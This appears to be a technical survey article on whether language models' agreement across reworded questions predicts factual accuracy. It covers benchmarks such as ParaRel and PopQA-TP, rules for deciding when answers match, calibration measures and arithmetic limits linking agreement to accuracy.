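# Paraphrase consistency of language model answers as a predictor of factual accuracy

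## What paraphrase consistency measures and why it might track accuracy

Paraphrase consistency is the degree to which a language model gives the same answer to different wordings of a question, whether or not that answer is true. Researchers study it partly because a model that changes its answer with the wording is unreliable, and partly because consistency might be a proxy for accuracy. An evaluator can count how often a model's answers match without knowing which answer is right.

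Paraphrase consistency can be tested on a single fact by asking a model for it in different wordings. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three prompts about where the painter Anne Redpath died: "Anne Redpath expired at", "Anne Redpath's life ended in" and "Anne Redpath passed away in". The answers in the example are Southampton, London and Edinburgh, respectively, and only Edinburgh is correct. An evaluator who tried only the third prompt would conclude that the model had learned where she died.

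Tests of this kind grew out of fill-in-the-blank probes. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built one called LAMA in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). It turns facts from sources such as Wikidata into sentences with a missing word ("Dante was born in ___"). They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank correctly. They wrote one template by hand for each Wikidata relation, such as place of birth, and found that for some relations other templates did better or worse. They therefore described LAMA scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, but it remained unclear how much the choice of template affected a given score.

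*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 phrasings for 38 relations. Other researchers had already tested question-answering systems for consistency, but ParaRel was among the first systematic checks of whether facts recovered by LAMA's method stayed the same when the prompts were reworded. They often changed, and even the most consistent model, BERT-large, a fill-in-the-blank model from Google with 340 million parameters, gave matching answers to only 61.1% of the pairs of wordings.

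### Agreement and accuracy are separate measurements

Elazar and colleagues score agreement on a question as the share of all pairs of its wordings that get the same answer. A question with n wordings has n(n−1)/2 pairs. The three Redpath prompts make three pairs, none with matching answers, so agreement is 0. If two of the three answers had been Edinburgh, agreement would have been one third.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches a reference answer. Elazar and colleagues compute it from the original LAMA wording alone. An evaluator can also average it over all the wordings, or grade only the most common answer to each question.

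The agreement score never uses the reference answer, so high or low agreement can go with right or wrong answers. BERT-large produced all four combinations on ParaRel:

| Combination | Fact requested | Right answer | Answers to three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | Capital of Wales | Cardiff | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff |
| Consistent and wrong | Maker of Yahoo! Messenger | Yahoo | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft |
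| Inconsistent, right on one wording | Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg |
| Inconsistent and wrong | Developer of iCloud | Apple | Microsoft, Google, Sony |

If a question has only one true answer, a model that changes its answer must be wrong on at least one wording. This doesn't hold for questions with several true answers. When Elazar and colleagues asked BERT-large for a country that borders Albania, it answered Greece, Turkey and Kosovo, two of which are correct. The researchers left relations with several true answers out of the consistency score.

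### Why agreement might track truth, and why it might not

Paraphrase consistency might track accuracy because a well-learned fact should survive rewording, while a guess should change with cues in the wording. Suppose a model gives Edinburgh a probability of 0.90 and London 0.04. A new phrasing might move those figures by a few points, but Edinburgh would still be the most likely answer. If the model has learned little about the subject and gives London 0.34 and Edinburgh 0.31, the same small shift could change the answer.

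Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compare the procedure to cross-examining a witness and formalize it using logic. They treat a model as a mixture of possible worlds, each with a probability and a set of statements that are true in it. A prompt's support for an answer is 1 minus the total probability of the worlds where the prompt is true and the answer is false, so support is full if there are no such worlds. Nobody can compute that total directly for a real model, so Wu and colleagues vary the context around a question and take stable answers as a sign of strong support.

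The worlds in that sum all belong to the model, however, so an answer can hold in every one of them and still be false. A model can learn a common error in its training text as firmly as a fact. Wu and colleagues concede that "a model can be consistent and still wrong". Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, give the example of a model that answers "politician" to three questions about the job of Stevie Cameron, a journalist, and gets a perfect consistency score. A baseline in ParaRel that always gives the most common answer for a relation, regardless of the subject, reaches 100% consistency with 23.1% accuracy.

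Disagreement is also ambiguous. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) concerns models that answer a question correctly and then fail on an equivalent paraphrase, which suggests that they have the fact but cannot retrieve it reliably. It argues for using inconsistency as a signal because it is hard to determine directly whether a model knows something. Clumsy phrasing can also affect answers, as Hagström and colleagues found in all the models they compared on this point. Sometimes a paraphrase unintentionally changes the meaning of the question, which is known as meaning drift. Rabinovich and colleagues cite an automatic paraphrase that turned a question about a song's composer into one about its vocalist, so a model would have been right to change its answer.

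Whether agreement predicts accuracy is therefore an empirical question, and the answer depends largely on the kind of errors a model makes. If most of them are guesses, they should change when the question is reworded, and low agreement will reveal them. Agreement will not reveal errors the model has firmly learned, because it will repeat them however the question is worded.

### The appeal of a signal without an answer key

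Measuring accuracy requires reference answers, which are scarce outside benchmarks. New questions from users usually have none, and on a specialised subject the evaluator may be unable to answer the question, which is often the reason for asking a model. Rabinovich and colleagues borrow their aim from web search, where engineers estimate the quality of a query's results without human judgments of relevance.

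An alternative to measuring agreement is to use the probability that a model assigns to its own words, but Wu and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot do this with closed models. Another is to ask the model how confident it is, but in their experiments the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. Measuring agreement requires only extra queries and a rule for deciding when two answers match. Evaluators still need to check on labelled questions that agreement tracks accuracy before relying on it elsewhere.

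### Rewording, resampling and logically related questions

Resampling consistency is agreement among several randomly sampled answers to one fixed wording of a question. It is easy to confuse with paraphrase consistency, which also counts matching answers but across different wordings. Rabinovich and colleagues measure the two separately. They measure paraphrase consistency with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, so the answers don't vary by chance. For resampling consistency, they keep the question fixed and draw ten answers at a temperature of 0.5, which lets the model pick less likely words.

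Either score can be high while the other is low. A model might give London a probability of 0.95 and Edinburgh 0.05 under one wording, and the reverse under another. Two random samples from the same wording will match about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), but the greedy answers to the two wordings differ. Another model might give Edinburgh 0.40 and six other cities 0.10 each under every wording. Its greedy answer never changes, so its paraphrase consistency is perfect, but two random samples match only 22% of the time. A study that draws one random answer per wording mixes both effects, and the disagreements it finds may come entirely from random sampling.

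Wu and colleagues use a related method in which they put a neutral sentence before the question and leave the question's wording unchanged. For instance, they precede a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 with "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career." They then score how much the distribution of answers changes. Their results for this method are not results for paraphrasing, which they also tested.

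Logically related questions are even further from paraphrases, because their correct answers may have to differ. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) adds a negation to each LAMA query. A model that completes "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with the same word has contradicted itself, even though its two answers match. Such tests examine whether a model's answers are logically compatible, which a paraphrase consistency score does not measure.

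### Single answers and whole models

Item-level prediction uses agreement on one question to predict whether the answer to that question is right. Rabinovich and colleagues do this with logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the chance of a correct answer from agreement and several other features of the question. Model-level prediction uses a model's average agreement to predict its average accuracy, for example to rank models on questions without labels.

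Agreement across paraphrases can predict which of a model's answers are right without predicting which of two models is more accurate. Suppose a hypothetical model A answers 60% of questions correctly, with agreement of 0.7 on each question it gets right and 0.5 on each it gets wrong, so its average agreement is 0.62. Hypothetical model B answers only 40% correctly, with agreement of 0.95 and 0.85 respectively, so its average is 0.89. Agreement perfectly separates right from wrong answers within each model, but anyone who chose the model with the higher average would pick the less accurate one. The reverse can also happen. If every answer from a 90%-accurate model had agreement of 0.9, and every answer from a 50%-accurate model had agreement of 0.5, the averages would rank the models correctly, but agreement would not help distinguish right from wrong answers within either model.

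Average accuracy can also stay the same while grades on individual questions change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with greedy decoding and graded each reply to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the small open model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on the original wordings and the same on the majority result across wordings. The two grades differed for 23.1% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

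### Three ways to express the strength of the link

**AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. If three right answers have agreement scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.8 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher score in five of the six right–wrong pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.8). The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The treatment of ties matters for agreement scores because, with three wordings, the pairwise score can only be 0, one third or 1.

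**Calibration** is the match between a stated confidence and how often answers given that confidence are correct. If a method assigns 70% to each of ten answers and seven are correct, it is calibrated at that level. Researchers often summarise the mismatch as expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a method gives 50 answers a score of 0.9, of which 30 are correct, and another 50 a score of 0.5, of which 20 are correct. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, so the expected calibration error is 0.2.

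AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a signal can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. When Wu and colleagues averaged results over 16 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard, short factual questions, paraphrase agreement had an AUROC of 0.773 but a calibration error of 0.411. An evaluator could use such scores to decide which answers to check first, but a score of 0.8 would not mean an 80% chance of being right. Correcting the scale requires labelled examples.

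**Rank correlation** measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for a perfect match, and it suits comparisons between models. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n²−1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models have accuracies of 30%, 45%, 60% and 80% and paraphrase agreement of 50%, 70%, 65% and 90%. Only the middle two models swap ranks, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Four of the 24 possible orderings give 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six, which makes it weak evidence of a link.

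Higher consistency can go with either higher or lower accuracy, depending on the models tested. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) plots accuracy against the share of consistent answers, with one point for each model on each dataset, and reports a correlation of 0.79 among larger models and −0.51 among smaller ones.

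## Rewording the questions and scoring agreement

Estimates of the link between agreement and accuracy depend on how the evaluator rewords the questions and decides whether two answers match. A rewording that changes a question's meaning can make a consistent model look inconsistent, and a loose rule for matching answers can hide real disagreement. Researchers have made these choices differently, so a score of 70% may mean different things on different benchmarks.

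### Rewordings written by hand

For each kind of simple fact, or relation, such as birthplace or capital city, researchers can write a few templates and insert thousands of subjects into them. To build ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues began with LAMA's single template for each relation and added correct paraphrases from a collection that other researchers had built automatically. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the answer of a known fact, and turned those sentences into templates. Finally, they wrote more templates, and two other experts corrected the whole set and discarded any templates they could not agree on. Each relation ended up with 2 to 20 templates, averaging 8.63.

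They also asked graduate students whether pairs of completed templates were paraphrases. The students gave the expected answer for 95.5% of 156 candidate pairs and for 98.3% of 61 control pairs, which deliberately mixed templates from different relations. Every model in the study also gave the right answer at least once with every template, so none of the templates was unusable.

The score also depends on how much the wording changes. BERT-large gave matching answers to 78.7% of pairs that kept the same syntax and vocabulary and differed only in details such as tense or word order. It gave matching answers to 67.5% of pairs that differed in syntax and 61.1% of pairs across the whole benchmark. The comparison is rough because these subsets contain different templates, but a benchmark of light edits will probably produce higher consistency scores than one that rewrites whole sentences.

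ParaRel's list of facts was more flawed than its templates. Hagström and colleagues found that the Audi R8 appeared twice, once as a racing car and once as a sports car, under the same name. The SNES-CD, a games console accessory, was also listed twice, with Sony as the maker in one entry and Nintendo in the other. Scoring consistency requires one right answer, so they removed every combination of subject and relation that occurred more than once. They dropped the relation for official languages because 280 of its 900 entries were duplicates. Their corrected version, ParaRel*, has 30 relations and 21,830 facts, down from 23,097.

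They then looked for features of the remaining questions that lower measured consistency without showing that a model's knowledge of the fact is inconsistent. Some templates produce unidiomatic sentences, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and consistency was lower on the six relations with such templates. It was also lower on the 12 of the 30 relations whose permitted answers overlap. The possible birthplaces, for example, include both Glasgow and Scotland. These answers don't contradict each other, and Elazar and colleagues define a city and its country as compatible, but exact matching counts them as a disagreement if a model gives one for each wording.

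Other features can raise the score. In nine relations, the answer often appears in the subject's name, as in "Nokia N9 is produced by Nokia", so a model can give the same answer every time by copying a word. Both versions of ParaRel also make the model choose from a fixed list of answers for each relation. The list for continents has five entries, so a model picking at random would give the same answer on 20% of pairs.

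PopQA-TP applies the template method to full questions. Rabinovich and colleagues started from PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions in 16 categories, and wrote between 3 and 10 alternative templates for each category, which gives 118,643 questions including the originals. Questions about directors, producers and screenwriters have ten rewordings each and make up just over half of the total, so an average over all the questions would mainly reflect how models handle film credits. Rabinovich and colleagues also report results by category.

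They checked the rewordings against the original questions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and identical texts score 1. The rewordings averaged a high 0.914, but two questions can have similar embeddings and still differ in meaning. For example, one of the hand-written alternatives to "What genre is Avatar: The Last Airbender?" is "Fans of what genre would like Avatar: The Last Airbender?" A programme can appeal to fans of a genre it does not belong to, so a careful model could reasonably give different answers.

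### Automatic rewordings and meaning drift

Templates are little use for a benchmark like TruthfulQA, where each question has its own form ("What happens if an earthworm is cut in half?"), so Raj and colleagues (2022) generated rewordings automatically. Rabinovich and colleagues cite the uneven quality of such rewordings as one obstacle to measuring consistency on TruthfulQA. The faults they list for automatic paraphrasing tools include ungrammatical questions ("Tap water's safe drinking?"), stray text at the end of questions, and the change from composer to vocalist described earlier.

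The change from composer to vocalist is the most damaging of these faults because the reworded question still makes sense. Suppose a model always correctly names a song's composer and its vocalist. An evaluator asks for the composer in five wordings, but one has drifted and asks for the vocalist. Four answers name the composer and one names the vocalist, so six of the ten pairs of answers match and agreement is 0.6, even though every answer is correct. In general, one drifted wording among n reduces perfect agreement to (n−2)/n. If the evaluator grades all five answers against the composer's name, the drifted wording also produces a false correctness flip.

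Rewordings that drift in meaning lower agreement scores most on questions the model gets right. Its answers to those questions would otherwise agree, whereas its guesses are scattered whether or not the meaning drifts. This makes agreement look like a weaker sign of accuracy than it is.

Drift has a larger effect on scores that count any disagreement within a set of rewordings. If 5% of rewordings drift, independently of one another, about 34% of sets of eight will contain at least one that drifts (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34).

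### Filtering generated rewordings

Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to reword the questions, then applied a series of filters to remove copies and rewordings whose meaning had changed. They gave the model each original question with a randomly chosen instruction. Some instructions were to change the structure, for example by reordering the clauses or replacing words with safe synonyms. Others were to use a particular tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. All of them required the model to keep the meaning unchanged.

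The next step removed near-copies. For each rewording, the researchers counted the words it shared with the original, divided by the length of the shorter question, and kept it only if the result was below 0.8. For example, if the original is "Who composed the song Perfect?", the rewording "Who composed the track Perfect?" shares four of its five words, so its overlap is exactly 0.8 and the filter would remove it. "Which vocalist recorded Perfect?" shares one of its four words and would pass. The filter makes a test harder by favouring larger changes in wording, but these are also more likely to alter the meaning.

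Two further checks were meant to catch changes in meaning. GPT-4.1-mini gave a yes-or-no judgment on whether each rewording could replace the original in the same context, with the same assumptions and the same answer. A separate, smaller model then tested for entailment (whether one text follows from another), and each rewording had to score at least 0.75 in both directions. A one-way test would miss added or missing conditions. For example, "Which Scottish city did Anne Redpath die in?" entails "Which city did Anne Redpath die in?", but not the reverse.

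Five annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions and decided whether both questions had exactly the same meaning. Their judgments agreed with the pipeline's for 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and 92.4% from GSM8K (school-level word problems). Word problems were the hardest to reword without changing their meaning, probably because they contain many conditions.

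GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and judged the rewordings, so it could have missed its own errors. Faghih and colleagues therefore repeated the GSM8K test with a second judge that also had to approve each rewording. With GPT-5 as that judge, agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%, and an average of 7.30 rewordings per question passed, down from 8.44 with GPT-4.1-mini alone. With GPT-5.4-mini, only 4.37 passed, so capable judges evidently differ a good deal in what they accept as the same question.

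The researchers compared the filters by mismatch rate, the share of questions where the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across the wordings. They concluded that stricter filtering left their findings intact, which is clearly true for the weaker models. Adding GPT-5 to the filter lowered the mismatch rate of LLaMA-3 8B only from 13.7% to 13.1% and slightly raised that of Qwen-3 0.6B. But the rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Although these changes involve only a dozen or so questions per model, they suggest that changes in meaning during rewording caused a substantial part of the small instability first measured in the strongest models.

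Average accuracy on GSM8K suggests the same thing. All 13 models, including those that answered about 94% of the original questions correctly, averaged between 3.3 and 6.4 percentage points lower on the rewordings. A few faulty rewordings that every model answered incorrectly would produce this pattern, but so would valid rewordings that were harder to follow.

### Rewordings chosen to cause errors

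*Hallucination-R1* trains a language model, the generator, to find rewordings that turn a right answer into a wrong one, whereas the methods so far ignore how a model will answer. The training uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. In the first stage, the generator earns a reward for rewordings that keep the meaning and differ from one another. In the next stage, it earns a reward only if the rewording also makes a question-answering model give a wrong or imprecise answer. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether the meaning has changed, and rewordings that change it earn no reward.

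The generator was trained on about 7,000 questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had answered correctly in their original form. The researchers then tested it against several models on new questions, again using only those that each model had first answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, a single rewording led Qwen2.5-3B to a wrong answer on 40.1% of questions, and at least one of five rewordings did so on 86.7%. For GPT-5, the figures were 9.9% and 26.0%. If each rewording had an independent 9.9% chance of leading GPT-5 to a wrong answer on any question, at least one of five would do so on about 41% of questions. The measured 26.0% is lower, which suggests that the failures were concentrated on a minority of questions.

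Searching for rewordings that make a model fail does not measure how often it fails on ordinary ones. Suppose there are 100 natural ways to ask a question and the model answers two of them incorrectly. A wording chosen at random causes an error 2% of the time, but a generator that has learned to find those two causes one every time. Evaluators can use the search to find weaknesses for testing or training a model, and a random sample to estimate how often users will encounter them. Counting only the worst result from five rewordings exaggerates the difference further.

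The instructions to the generator also contributed to the difficulty. They included a request for "confusing stylistic patterns" and suggestions to use double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. DeepSeek-V3 received the same instructions without special training. On TruthfulQA, a single rewording by DeepSeek-V3 turned 50.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's right answers wrong, compared with 45.5% for the trained generator. On the worst of five rewordings, the trained generator was slightly ahead, at 85.8% against 84.5%. But DeepSeek-V3 was judging its own rewordings here, and it accepted 97.7% of them.

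Some of the counted failures may be due to drift, where the rewording changes the question's meaning. Human annotators accepted 83.0% of the trained generator's rewordings in a sample of 100 TruthfulQA questions, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% over the full set. The gap is small, but training a generator to cause errors rewards it for exploiting whatever the judge misses. Even without drift, these rewordings should not be used to test whether agreement predicts accuracy. The second stage rewards the generator for breaking right answers, which lowers agreement on the questions where it should be high if it predicts accuracy.

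### Deciding when two answers match

Evaluators commonly use one of five rules to compare the answers, and these rules can give very different scores to the same answers. For example, a hypothetical question might ask for a German politician's occupation, with "politician" as the reference answer. Five wordings of the question produce the answers "politician", "politician", "German politician", "journalist" and "architect", which gives ten pairs to compare.

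| Rule | Treatment of the five answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Only the two identical answers match | 0.10 |
| Embedding similarity | Each pair gets a score for closeness, and the evaluator averages the ten scores | 0.45 |
| Mutual entailment | Two answers match if each follows from the other, which only the identical pair satisfies | 0.10 |
| Grouping by meaning | The three "politician" answers form one group, with three matching pairs | 0.30 |
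| Correctness labels | The three right answers match one another, and so do the two wrong ones | 0.40 |

ParaRel scores agreement by **exact match**. This method takes little compute, is easy to reproduce, and works well in ParaRel because the model must choose from a list. When the model answers freely, exact match counts every difference in phrasing as a disagreement unless the evaluator normalizes the answers first. For instance, Faghih and colleagues convert numbers to a standard form so that 0.25 and 1/4 count as equal.

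**Embedding similarity** is the rule in PopQA-TP, where Rabinovich and colleagues average the cosine similarity of every pair of answers. They measured a similarity of 0.70 between "politician" and "German politician". The table uses that figure for two pairs, 1 for the identical pair and an assumed 0.30 for each of the seven unrelated pairs, so the average is (1 + 1.4 + 2.1)/10 = 0.45. This average differs from the share of answers that match, and a set of completely different answers can still score well above zero.

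**Mutual entailment** counts two answers as matching if a model estimates that each follows from the other. Rabinovich and colleagues report an entailment score of 0.588 from "German politician" to "politician" but only 0.075 in the other direction, because most politicians are not German. With a threshold of 0.5 in both directions, the two answers do not match. Requiring entailment in only one direction would make them match and raise the score for the set from 0.10 to 0.30.

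**Grouping by meaning** puts equivalent answers together before calculating a score. A person or model that sees the question can sort the answers, and would probably accept "German politician" as the same answer here. The evaluator must then choose how to summarise the groups, since the share of matching pairs is 0.30 but the largest group contains 0.60 of the answers.

Faghih and colleagues use a third summary, applied to grades or numerical results. They calculate the probability that two randomly drawn answers differ, 1 − Σp², where p is the share of answers in each category. For five answers in groups of three, one and one, this is 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.56, so the chance of a match is 0.44. This is higher than the share of matching pairs, 0.30, because the same answer can be drawn twice and always matches itself. If a is the share of matching pairs among n answers, the chance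 of a match is (1 + (n−1)a)/n. Three different answers therefore get one third instead of 0. The difference shrinks as the number of wordings grows, but it can distort comparisons between questions with different numbers of rewordings.

An evaluator can score agreement by comparing **correctness labels**, the grades given to the answers, instead of the answers themselves. This requires a reference answer for each question. The method can show how stable a benchmark score is, but it cannot indicate accuracy on questions without a reference answer.

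### Choosing a rule for long and short answers

Raj and colleagues tested scoring rules against human judgments of whether answers to TruthfulQA questions meant the same thing. Rabinovich and colleagues report that, in this test, entailment correlated better with the human judgments than cosine similarity did when answers were a sentence or a short paragraph long. They give the example of two answers about the benefits of eating apples, one describing a nutritious fruit and the other a healthy food. A reader would treat the answers as roughly equivalent, but they share few words, so their embeddings might not be close.

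The PopQA-TP study measured agreement with cosine similarity instead of an entailment model because most of its answers are one or a few words long. Entailment models are designed for sentences, and their scores for single words vary for reasons unrelated to agreement. In one comparison, "architect" paired with itself scored 0.876, while "actress" paired with itself scored 0.927. Cosine similarity gave both pairs a score of 1. It is also symmetric, so the order of the answers doesn't matter.

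These are good reasons to avoid entailment for single words, but they do not show that cosine similarity matches human judgments on short answers. Two dates a year apart, or two towns in the same county, may have similar embeddings although at most one can be right. For names, dates and places, an evaluator can get a clearer score by standardising spellings and aliases and then grouping the answers that match. Cosine similarity is more useful for answers that can overlap in meaning, such as occupations and genres.

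The evaluator also has to decide how much of each reply to compare. Two of the models tested on PopQA-TP often continued for several sentences, so Rabinovich and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each reply. Otherwise, the scores would have depended partly on how much extra text the models produced.

### Wrong answers and abstentions that look consistent

Scoring agreement by correctness counts all wrong answers as the same. For example, BERT-large's three answers for the developer of iCloud (Microsoft, Google and Sony) would agree perfectly because all three are wrong. Faghih and colleagues scored disagreement on mathematics problems both by grade and by numerical result. On MATH-500, LLaMA-3 8B's answers to two wordings of a problem had a 0.11 chance of receiving different grades but a 0.45 chance of giving different numerical results. For GPT-4.1, the chances were 0.03 and 0.05.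 The two measures differ most for inaccurate models because those models give more wrong answers.

They did not compare the content of answers on the two factual benchmarks, so the labels may hide the same kind of disagreement there. GPT-4.1-mini had mixed labels on 18.0% of SimpleQA question sets, compared with 29.7% for GPT-4.1, but it may not have been more consistent. 79.9% of its answers to the original questions were wrong, against 50.0% for GPT-4.1, and the labels do not distinguish between repeating one error and making a new one each time.

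A related problem is that frequent abstentions can be mistaken for stable knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 0.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly, yet Faghih and colleagues report mixed labels in just 4.2% of its question sets. The model declined to answer 95.9% of the original questions, so most sets consisted entirely of abstentions. On TruthfulQA, where it declined 42.9% of the time, 29.9% of its sets had mixed labels.

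The opposite can happen when a model abstains on some wordings of a question but not others. Qwen-3 1.7B had mixed labels on 47.2% of SimpleQA question sets, although it answered only 1.1% of the original questions correctly and only 2.4% correctly in at least one wording. In at least 44.8% of the sets, then, it gave a mix of wrong answers and abstentions. This instability matters to users, who would sometimes get a false answer and sometimes a refusal, but it is not evidence that the model knows the fact and retrieves it unreliably.

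Evaluators can avoid both problems by reporting how often the model abstains and measuring agreement on the content of the remaining answers. If they leave abstentions in, the score again depends on the matching rule. Exact match counts "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" as a disagreement, while a rule based on meaning would probably count them as the same answer.

### How often grades change when the wording changes

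Faghih and colleagues tested the 13 models on random samples of 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about 5 points between the original wordings and the full sets, and the largest change was 7.3 points. Grades on individual questions were much less stable. Up to 23% of questions received a different grade when the researchers replaced the original answer's grade with the majority result, and in the worst cases more than 47% of question sets had mixed labels.

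| Model and benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Change in average accuracy across wordings | Mismatch rate | Sets with mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | −0.9 points | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | −2.6 points | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | −4.3 points | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 94.4% | −3.9 points | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SimpleQA | 0.9% | +0.1 points | 2.6% | 4.2% |
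| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.9% | −2.1 points | 19.0% | 29.9% |
| Qwen-3 4B, TruthfulQA | 35.7% | +2.9 points | 19.0% | 47.4% |

Gains and losses nearly cancelled out for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, as they did for Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording. When the researchers took the majority result across wordings, it lost 11.3% of those questions (4.3% of the total) and gained 7.2% of the others (4.4% of the total), a net gain of 0.1 points. It answered 49.2% of the questions correctly in at least one wording, but only 25.0% in every wording.

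Four language models graded each factual answer, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed, including both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. This rule is probably one reason the TruthfulQA results cover only 343 to 419 of the 511 sampled questions across the 13 models. If the missing questions had more ambiguous answers than the rest, the results may understate how often grades change.

The mixed-label rates are also less certain than the mismatch rates. The same paper gives separate rates for questions the model originally got right and wrong, which should combine to give the overall rate. For mixed labels, they combine to about 26% of sets for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, compared with the reported 15%, and about 7% for Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleQA, compared with the reported 4.2%. The mismatch rate for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K is 3.1% by either calculation. The mixed-label figures are therefore stronger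 evidence that disagreement is common than of its exact rate.

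## What agreement can and cannot establish by arithmetic

An evaluator computes agreement and accuracy from the same answers, so some relations between the two hold for every model. Low agreement on a question limits how often the model can be right about it, but high agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because the repeated answer may be false.

### The ceiling on accuracy

A model gives answer k to some share p_k of all valid wordings of a question. If an evaluator draws two wordings independently, the chance that both get answer k is p_k². Summing over all answers gives the expected agreement, A = Σp_k².

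One term in that sum is p_c², where p_c is the share of answers that are right. This term cannot be larger than the whole sum, so p_c ≤ √A. If agreement is 0.36, at most 60% of the answers can be right. A model can get close to this limit only if its wrong answers hardly ever match one another, since matching wrong answers also add to agreement. On a question with four options, only three are wrong, so some wrong answers have to repeat and the limit falls to about 54%.

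The cap also applies to averages over a benchmark, because the mean of several numbers' square roots is never larger than the square root of the numbers' mean. In tests by Hagström and colleagues, LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, had an average accuracy of 0.75, which is above its average agreement of 0.71 but below the cap of √0.71, or about 0.84. The comparison is only an illustration, because they measured accuracy on a single wording of each question.

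The cap assumes that the matching rule puts all right answers in one group. Suppose a model gives "Glasgow" as a birthplace for half the wordings and "Scotland" for the other half, and the grader accepts both. Exact matching gives agreement of 0.5 and a cap of 0.71, although every answer is right.

If agreement (A) is 0.2, no answer has a share above 0.45, so the model is wrong on most wordings. Agreement of 0.82 is much less informative. If the most common answer has share m, the others total 1 − m, so A is at most m² + (1 − m)². For A to reach 0.82, m must be at least 0.90, and it must be below 0.91 because m cannot exceed the square root of A. The model therefore gives one answer to about 90% of the wordings. The same agreement score is consistent with the model being right about 90% of the time, if that answer is correct, or at most 10% of the time, if it is not.

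An evaluator who wants a model to be right on at least 90% of wordings can therefore reject any question with agreement below 0.81 without knowing the correct answer. Some of the questions that pass will be ones the model consistently gets wrong. For example, BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger three times.

### Estimating agreement from a few wordings

If n_k of the tested wordings get answer k, the number of agreeing pairs is Σn_k(n_k − 1)/2. If five wordings split 3 to 2, the larger group contains three pairs and the smaller group one, so 4 of the 10 pairs agree and the score is 0.4.

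Averaged over many random draws of wordings, this score equals A, whereas the sum of the squared observed shares tends to be too high.

Scores for single questions are still very rough. Suppose a model gives one answer to 60% of all possible wordings and another to 40%, so that A is 0.52. A random set of five wordings can score only 1 (perfect consistency), 0.6 or 0.4, with probabilities of 9%, 34% and 58%. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of this noise, but it does not correct for wordings that all come from one generator that phrases questions differently from real users.

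The square-root cap can be wrong for small sets. If three wordings get three different answers, no pairs agree and the square root of the score is 0, yet one answer may be right. Counting pairs directly is safer for the wordings actually tested. In the 3 to 2 split, four right answers would produce six agreeing pairs, but only four pairs agree, so at most three answers can be right.

### When average agreement equals average accuracy

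Average agreement equals average accuracy if answers given to a certain share of wordings are right on the same share of questions. Suppose that, on each of ten questions, a model gives one answer to 80% of the wordings and a different answer to 20%. Agreement is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on every question. If the common answer is right on eight questions and the rare answer is right on the other two, accuracy across all wordings is also (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2)/10 = 0.68.

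Agreement and accuracy match because the share of wordings that give an answer equals the probability that it is true. In general, an answer given by a share q of its question's wordings adds q² to total agreement. It adds q to total accuracy if it is true and nothing if it is false, so if a fraction q of the answers with that share are true, they also add q² to accuracy on average. If this holds for every value of q, the two totals are equal. Agreement and accuracy need not match on any single question, and in the example accuracy is always 0.8 or 0.2.

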